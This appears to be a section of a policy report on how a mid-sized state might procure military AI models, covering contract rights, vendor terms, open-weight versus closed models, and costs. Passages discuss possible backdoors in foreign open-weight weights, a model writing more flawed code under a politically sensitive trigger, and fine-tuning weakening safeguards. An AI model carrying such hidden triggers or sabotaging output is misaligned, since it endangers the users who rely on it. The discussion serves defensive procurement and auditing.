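In August 2025 the Pentagon published a guide on acquiring intellectual property rights in AI systems, including the rights needed to modify and upgrade them. Trope argues that this strategy was coherent, but that the department undermined it within months by using threats to pursue its aims. A supplier that has seen a customer threaten another company has more reason to withhold its model weights.

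### Why suppliers refuse, and what they might accept

Suppliers have good reasons to refuse some of these rights. Leading models are expensive to develop, and anyone who steals a copy of the weights gets most of the benefit. The state can offer to keep the weights on approved servers and let the supplier inspect their security. A supplier could also deliver a tool that trains adapters on the state's network without exposing the base model. The army could then correct drift, but its auditors couldn't examine the weights.

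Liability is a second difficulty. If the army retrains the drone model and the model then misclassifies an ambulance as a truck, the supplier won't want the blame. The contract can make the supplier responsible for the version it delivered and the state responsible for every version it changes. The hash in the log would show which version was running.

Officials in a hurry may give suppliers' safety objections too little attention. Fine-tuning can weaken safeguards, so a supplier may fear that its model will help someone commit a crime. The state and the supplier could agree on a list of refusals that the state will preserve, with tests after every retraining. Suppliers also worry that an audit will reveal trade secrets about how they train their models. Auditors could read the training records on the supplier's premises and take away only their findings, provided the supplier can't edit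 them.

The supplier's right to suspend a service is probably the most divisive contract term. *AI in defence: When supplier guardrails meet operational reality*, an article by the law firm Hogan Lovells, illustrates this with a fictional product called Raven Assist, which sorts sensor data. The supplier forbids its use to select or guide lethal force and may suspend the service if the customer breaks this rule. A contractor then connects Raven Assist to another system, and Raven Assist's output becomes one of several inputs to a decision about where to send a drone. The customer points out that a person made the decision, but the supplier thinks the use is too close to targeting.

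Hogan Lovells advises suppliers to back important limits with technical controls, such as permissions and approval routes, because wording alone is too vague. That would make disputes less likely, but if the supplier operates the controls, it regains the live access the state wanted to remove. A better compromise for the state is to run the agreed controls in its own harness and let an inspector chosen by both sides read the logs. If the supplier suspects a breach, the service continues while they settle the dispute, as it does under the US disputes clause.

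Negotiating over price may resolve some of these arguments. A permanent licence costs the supplier future income, and a small company's intellectual property may be most of what it owns. The medium-sized state could pay more for permanent use of one version and accept weaker rights over later ones. If it can't afford everything, it should secure ownership of its own data first, because it can use that data with any supplier's model.

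The state has to settle all of this before it signs, since procurement law often limits how much the parties can change a contract afterwards. Britain's new fast route for buying software and AI allows three months, whereas large contracts used to take an average of 6.5 years. Few project teams could negotiate eight unfamiliar rights in three months, so CSIS wants the ministry to write standard clauses once and reuse them.

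## How far commercial products meet the requirements

Contract rights are useful only if some supplier will sell them. For its staff model, the medium-sized state can choose between four arrangements:

- a closed model in an accredited government cloud
- a closed model on disconnected hardware in the army's own building
- an open-weight model that the state or a contractor adapts
- a model that a national company or institute trains

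The table compares them, using contract terms and technical manuals where suppliers publish them. "Claim" marks an answer that rests on the seller's word.

| Question | Closed, government cloud | Closed, own disconnected hardware | Open-weight, adapted | Nationally trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can it run without the supplier? | No | Without a connection (claim), while the contract lasts | Yes | Yes, if the state holds the weights |
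| Can auditors inspect it? | Inputs and outputs only | Inputs and outputs only | Weights, but rarely all the training data | Weights and data, if the contract allows |
| Can the army retrain it? | Mainly by adding documents to a reference library | The same | Yes, and it owns the new weights (claim) | Yes (claim) |
| Can the state freeze and replace it? | The supplier largely controls versions | Freeze it until the contract ends | Yes | Freeze it, but a second national supplier may not exist |
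| Does the state approve effects? | Yes, if it owns the harness | Yes, if it owns the harness | Yes, if it owns the harness | Yes, if it owns the harness |

The last row doesn't vary, because buying a model doesn't settle who may fire a weapon or change a network. But suppliers increasingly sell parts of the harness too. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, April 2026) announced a "gateway" that sends each request to a model according to cost, speed and accuracy. Choosing which model gets which task is one of the six powers that Wei and Shu reserve for the state, so a ministry that buys such a gateway should write the routing rules and keep the logs itself.

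### Google's terms for closed models

Google's air-gapped cloud is the best-documented closed product. According to Google Cloud, the US government has authorised it for Secret and Top Secret work, and Gemini is available on it. Google's contract terms, last changed in April 2026, are much more restrictive than the promise of permanent disconnection suggests.

Google's terms allow customers to use Gemini and the other generative models on its agent platform only in an installation that Google operates. Customers send requests through an interface and may not download any part of a model. The servers can be in the army's own building with no outside connection, but whoever runs the model answers to an American company.

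The terms also limit an audit. Customers may not reverse engineer a model, including by "using prompts to discover training data". The Microsoft back-door scanner described earlier works by making a model reproduce its training data, so auditors who tried this on Gemini would breach the contract. Google may suspend the service on suspicion alone. Customers may run benchmark tests, but if they publish the results they must include everything others need to repeat the tests. A ministry could not meet this condition if it wanted to tell parliament that the model had failed a test based on secret reports.

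Replacing the model would be harder too. Customers may not use a Google model's output to create or improve a similar model. If the army had collected 10,000 good summaries from Gemini, it could not use them to fine-tune the model that replaced Gemini. Google also owns the intellectual property in any Google model that a customer fine-tunes, although nobody else may use that version. Google does not claim ownership of adapters, except for any Google property they contain. But an adapter is useless without its base model, and customers must delete Google's models when the contract ends.

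Other clauses would affect daily work. Google can change its list of prohibited uses during the contract. Customers may not use the generative models for clinical purposes, which would rule out asking the staff model how to treat a casualty. Customers who run Google's other air-gapped software themselves must install each new release within 30 days of notice. An army that needs a month for testing and transfer would have no time to spare, and it couldn't keep the same version throughout a long campaign.

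These are standard terms, and governments can negotiate different ones, as the United States probably has done. A medium-sized state has less bargaining power and should assume it will get the standard terms unless it asks for something else early.

Fine-tuning is also limited. Google Cloud suggests that customers give Gemini a searchable store of their own documents, "eliminating the need for fine tuning or retraining the models". This works for adding new orders and intelligence reports, but it can't remove a refusal that Google trained into the model.

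### Gemini on a locked server

Cirrascale, an American company that rents out AI computing, offers a smaller isolated system. VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) describes it as a Dell server with eight NVIDIA chips that runs Gemini without an internet connection. The details come from Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, who expected general sales to begin in June or July.

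The server uses confidential computing, in which the hardware encrypts a program and its data so that even the machine's owner can't read them. It holds Gemini's weights only in memory that is erased when the power goes off. If somebody tampers with the server, it shuts down and stays unusable until it goes back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google.

This protects Google's weights well but suits a field headquarters badly. The server can lose power when a generator fails or the headquarters moves, and Driggers didn't explain how it then gets its model back. The server also needs a private connection to Google to get a new version of Gemini. Customers who allow no connection at all receive a new server instead, so a state with a server in each of its six brigades would have to swap all six for every upgrade. An army also can't normally send back hardware that has processed secrets.

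Driggers calls the server "completely outside of Google". A buyer should ask whether Google's standard terms still apply, because under those terms only Google may operate the generative models.

Google says its own field server has US accreditation at Impact Level 5, so American rules would not let a brigade put secret orders on it.

### Microsoft as a host for other companies' models

In February, Microsoft (2026) announced that customers would be able to run large AI models while completely disconnected. But in June, Microsoft's technical document *What is Foundry Local on Azure Local?* still described the product as a preview, available only on request. The product runs models but has no listed function for training them.

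Microsoft's platform accepts models from a customer's own store, so the army could fine-tune an open-weight model elsewhere and load it. Under a July agreement, Microsoft also offers Mistral's models for fully disconnected use, according to Telecompaper's *Microsoft cements AI infrastructure alliance with Mistral in multibillion-dollar deal*. The state could therefore own a European model while renting the American platform it runs on.

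The analysis firm Directions on Microsoft (2025) found that customers had to show a "validated business need" before Microsoft let them run the platform disconnected, and that Microsoft didn't define the phrase. Customers who want support also can't fall more than six months behind the current version. The army could keep the same model for years, but to stay supported it would have to update the underlying software at least twice a year and repeat its acceptance tests each time.

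### Open weights from Palantir and NVIDIA

The Palantir–NVIDIA offer of June 2026 comes closest to meeting the requirements on paper. NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments* promises local training and ownership of weights, and says that agencies can keep improving its Nemotron models with new data. These are vendor claims. NVIDIA writes of "frontier-quality" models but publishes no test of a model that a customer has adapted.

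Auditors would learn more from Nemotron than from most open-weight models. In the Harvard lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) pointed out that NVIDIA releases a good amount of the training data, though not all. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) surveyed 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full account of its data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

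The weak point is the software around the model. Palantir's platform controls which data the model may use and keeps the records. The customer would own the model but rent the software layer that Wei and Shu want the state to own. A customer that left Palantir could keep the weights but might have to rebuild the permissions, data connections and logs. The offer is for US agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, so a ministry in another country would have to negotiate its own version.

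### The gap between open and closed models

A state that chooses open weights gives up some capability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this gap by taking each open model's score on an index of general benchmarks and counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached that score.

| Open-weight model | Country | Score | Closed model that got there first | Lag on 3 December 2026 |
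|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 337 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | 323 | Claude Fable 5 | 177 days |

The best public closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Until a better open model comes out, the lag grows by one day every day. Kimi was 64 days behind when its developer released the weights on 4 November. If the army started work that day and needs 60 days to audit, transfer and install the model, its officers will begin using it in early January. By then its lag will be

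64 + 60 = 124 days

or about four months. A closed model would need most of the same work, so the army's own delay is no reason to prefer one.

An isolated customer may also be unable to buy the best closed model. The Gemini models that Sambi announced for Google's distributed cloud were from the Flash series, which Google designs to be fast and cheap, although Driggers says his server runs "full blown Gemini". The gap may therefore be smaller on an isolated network than in public. But Raschka notes that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models, and a great power's armed forces might get those models first.

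The gap is wider in cyber security. Barry's October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier. That is a long time in this field, as the AI Security Institute's tests showed when GPT-5.6 Sol's successors performed much better than it had. A state that defends its headquarters network with an open-weight agent has to expect some attackers to have better agents.

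The gap between open and closed models matters much less for staff work. Mozilla estimates that open models can do tasks of a given length about 4.4 months after closed ones, and that either kind is adequate for tasks that take a person less than eight hours. Summarising 30 reports on a river crossing takes well under eight hours. EdgeRunner's results on military questions suggest that fine-tuning can also make up some of the difference.

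### Why Chinese origin matters

The best open-weight models for general work and for cyber security come from China. GLM-5, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which Lambert lists among the key open-weight releases of 2026, are also Chinese.

A Chinese model on an air-gapped network can't send prompts to Beijing, but its weights could contain a back door. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges companies to support state intelligence work, so a developer could hardly refuse an order to plant one. This doesn't show that any developer has received such an order, but auditors would struggle to rule out a back door. They wouldn't have the full training data, and Microsoft tested its back-door scanner only on models far smaller than the leading open-weight ones, which can have a trillion parameters.

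A model can also behave harmfully without anyone ordering it to. In November 2025 the US security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, wrote seriously flawed code in 19% of ordinary tests. When the prompt placed the customer's industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to about 27%. CrowdStrike suspected that this was a side effect of political training rather than deliberate sabotage. An army that used such a model to write software would get some flawed code even without the mention of Tibet, and testers would miss the increase unless their prompts mentioned it.

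American and European models could contain back doors too, and the medium-sized state can't inspect them any better than Chinese ones, but the likely motive for planting one differs. A state that may have to fight China, or a country China supports, has much more to fear from a Chinese model. Allies may also refuse to share intelligence with a network that runs one.

By Raschka's measure, choosing Amazon's Ergo over Kimi gives up 177 − 93 = 84 days of progress, a small loss for an army that mainly wants summaries. Another alternative is Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model from October 2026. Microsoft (2026) reports that Mistral trained it in its own European data centres and that it has 1 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active for any one input. The state could still use a Chinese model to translate public documents, where a hidden fault would do little harm, but it shouldn't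 let one control an agent on a secret network.

American open-weight models also carry a political risk. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The state would still have any weights it downloaded before a ban, which is a good reason to download a promising model before deciding whether to use it.

### What France, Britain and Canada have chosen

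France relies on a national supplier and its own networks. In late 2024 its armed forces ministry launched GenIAI, a set of language-model services for translation, summaries and office work, on its secure internal network, Intradef. *France's Military AI Ambitions* (2026), a commentary from the Singaporean research school RSIS, reports that more than 100,000 people have used it. This shows that a ministry can offer such a service widely on a network it controls, but it is little evidence of how GenIAI would perform on a secret network or in a field headquarters.

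The ministry prefers Mistral's models to American ones. On 16 December 2025 it awarded Mistral a three-year framework agreement, managed by the ministry's defence AI agency, AMIAD (Army Recognition). The armed forces and public bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission and the navy's hydrographic service can use the agreement. Mistral promised to deploy its products on France's own infrastructure (Marchandon, 2026, *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*).

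Even so, France depends on foreign hardware. It fully controls its defence supercomputer, ASGARD, and the French company Orange manages the software. But the American company Hewlett-Packard designed the machine, and NVIDIA supplies the chips. RSIS calls the French approach "bounded sovereignty", which is fair because France can run its models without anyone's permission but can't replace the chips without American help.

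Britain uses both British and foreign suppliers. In September 2025 its Ministry of Defence signed a £400 million contract for Google's air-gapped cloud, and it is now paying a British company for the Sovereign Harness. Cosine, a British model company, also sells to defence contractors such as BAE Systems and is backed by a government partnership for sovereign AI. In *Cosine COO* (Biggs, 2026), co-founder Yang Li said that Cosine trains its own models, installs them behind an air gap and agrees an update schedule with each customer. Customers also get the tools that Cosine's engineers use, so they can fine-tune the models on their own data.

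According to Li, Cosine meets the requirements for isolation and local retraining better than Google does, but nobody has published an independent test of this. Customers use the models under a licence, so they should check what happens when the licence ends. Li claims that Cosine's models are twice as good as the leading ones, but only in some old programming languages. This is useful for maintaining aircraft software, but it doesn't show that the models write better orders.

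Britain's mix of suppliers spreads the risk, provided they are interchangeable. If the harness ran only on Google's cloud, losing access to it would stop every model at once.

In October 2026, Canada's government committed up to C$1.6 billion for a stake in the language-model company Cohere (Prime Minister of Canada, *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI*, 2026). *Ottawa’s $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise* (Potter, 2026) reported that the deal includes a commitment to stay Canadian. NVIDIA is investing alongside the government. A month earlier, Cohere had agreed to merge with Germany's Aleph Alpha, subject to regulators' approval (Potter, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*, 2026). If the merger goes ahead, a German ministry that chose Aleph Alpha because it was German would have a Canadian supplier, so contracts with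 national companies also need a clause on changes of ownership.

Military use of Cohere's models is modest so far. WebWire's *Thales and Cohere Reach New Milestone as Royal Canadian Navy Advances AI*, a company press release, describes a project to help maintain patrol and support ships. Maintenance is a sensible place to start because technicians can check the models' answers against the ship.

Smaller countries can train models too. A Swiss public consortium trained one on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code, as Mozilla notes. Auditors could trace a fault in it to its source, which they can't do with Kimi or Gemini. But a public budget buys a much smaller model than the leading companies can afford.

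### What the staff model would cost

Suppose the medium-sized state runs an open-weight model on two large servers in the capital and on a small server in each of its six brigades, with two spares. It employs 21 specialists: five so that one is always on duty, ten for retraining, and six liaison officers, one in each brigade. It accepts that a broken field server may have to wait for repair. The prices below are rough assumptions, and all servers last four years.

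| Item | Calculation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 21 × $150,000 | $3,150,000 |
| Large servers | 2 × $400,000 ÷ 4 | $200,000 |
| Field servers | 8 × $50,000 ÷ 4 | $100,000 |
| Training users on one new model | 1,000 hours × $75 | $75,000 |
| Two audits | 480 hours × $150 | $72,000 |
| Electricity for the large servers | 2 × 240 kWh × 365 × $0.20 | $35,000 |
| Total | | about $3.6 million |

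People account for 87% of the total cost. Doubling the price of every server would add only about 8%, but however much a state spent, it couldn't run the system if it couldn't recruit the specialists.

In a public cloud the same work would look absurdly cheap. Microsoft charges $0.70 per million tokens that Mistral Large 4 reads and $2.10 per million that it writes. If the brigades send 120 requests an hour around the clock, each with 10,000 tokens of reports and 1,000 tokens of summary, the daily bill is

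28.8 × $0.70 + 2.88 × $2.10 ≈ $26

or about $9,600 a year. The rest of the $3.6 million pays for isolation, retraining and independence from the host.

Sellers price closed models on the customer's own hardware in several ways. Cirrascale charges per user, per token or a flat fee for each server. Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* describes a single licence with unlimited use, "all you can eat per server". An army should take the flat fee even if it costs more in peacetime, because its use of the models will surge in a war and the supplier could tell from token-based bills how busy each headquarters was.

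If training a national language model cost $300 million and the model stayed useful for two years, the state would pay $150 million a year. That is about 40 times the cost of running an open-weight model, and the state would still need the servers and specialists.

The sums are very different for the drone model. Labelling one million frames at 30 seconds each takes about 8,300 hours, or five people for a year. Training on those frames, each used 100 times, on a chip that processes 200 images per second takes

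1,000,000 × 100 ÷ 200 = 500,000 seconds

or about six days. The medium-sized state can therefore afford its own recognition model even though it can't afford its own leading language model.

### "Sovereign enough"

Few people who write about this subject think complete independence is realistic. Gulf News' *Who controls the battlefield as AI transforms modern warfare?* quotes an anonymous representative of an American company, who told the news agency AFP at a NATO conference in November 2026, "You don't need to be 100 percent sovereign, but sovereign enough". Companies of that kind benefit if buyers agree. But Al Jundi's *Military Artificial Intelligence and Digital Sovereignty Towards Defence Without Dependence*, an article in an Emirati military magazine, has no such interest and reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that a state should manage its dependence so that no supplier can use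 it to apply political pressure.

The trouble with "sovereign enough" is that it can excuse almost any purchase. A ministry can make it stricter by deciding, for each task, how long the army must be able to continue without any foreign supplier. For the medium-sized state, the answers might be:

| Task | How long without foreign help | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Marking vehicles in drone video | A whole war, with retraining | Nationally trained model |
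| Summarising secret reports | A whole war, at a fixed standard | Open-weight model on its own servers |
| Guarding the headquarters network | A whole war, with some loss of ability | Closed agent if available, open-weight agent as a reserve |
| Drafting unclassified letters | A few days | Closed model in a cloud |

Network defence is the hardest case because a closed agent would do it better today, but the army would be most likely to lose access to that agent in the kind of crisis in which attacks increase. Keeping an open-weight agent ready is probably worth the yearly cost, even if it is never used, because staff could take over a task like writing letters but couldn't monitor thousands of connections a second.

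Complete independence has one advantage: a state that trains its own models doesn't have to predict which foreign government will object to which war. That may justify the cost for a great power with a large AI industry, but the medium-sized state would have to take the $150 million a year from ammunition, air defence or the salaries of the people who maintain its existing models.

Several allies could share the cost of a data centre, but they would tend to need it at the same time. Suppose five countries each use one large server in peacetime and four in a crisis. A shared pool of eight servers is enough if only one country is in a crisis (4 + 4 × 1 = 8), but if all five are, they need 20. The allies have to agree in advance how much each country gets, and each should keep enough hardware at home for its essential tasks.

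Audits are easier to share than servers, because no country has to wait for access in a crisis. Five countries that intend to use the same open-weight model can divide the back-door scans, test attacks and field tests between them and compare results. Each country still has to test the version it has fine-tuned.

Interoperability, the ability of allied forces to use their systems together, is the usual argument for buying the same products as allies. The argument is weaker for models than for ammunition, because two armies can exchange reports and vehicle positions in a common format without running the same model. If allies use different models, one bad update also can't mislead the whole alliance. Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, NATO's head of cyber and digital transformation, told AFP that the obstacle is often permission rather than technology, citing classification boundaries and national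 rules. If those rules forbid a brigade to send its drone footage to the allied brigade beside it, running the same model would not allow them to share it.
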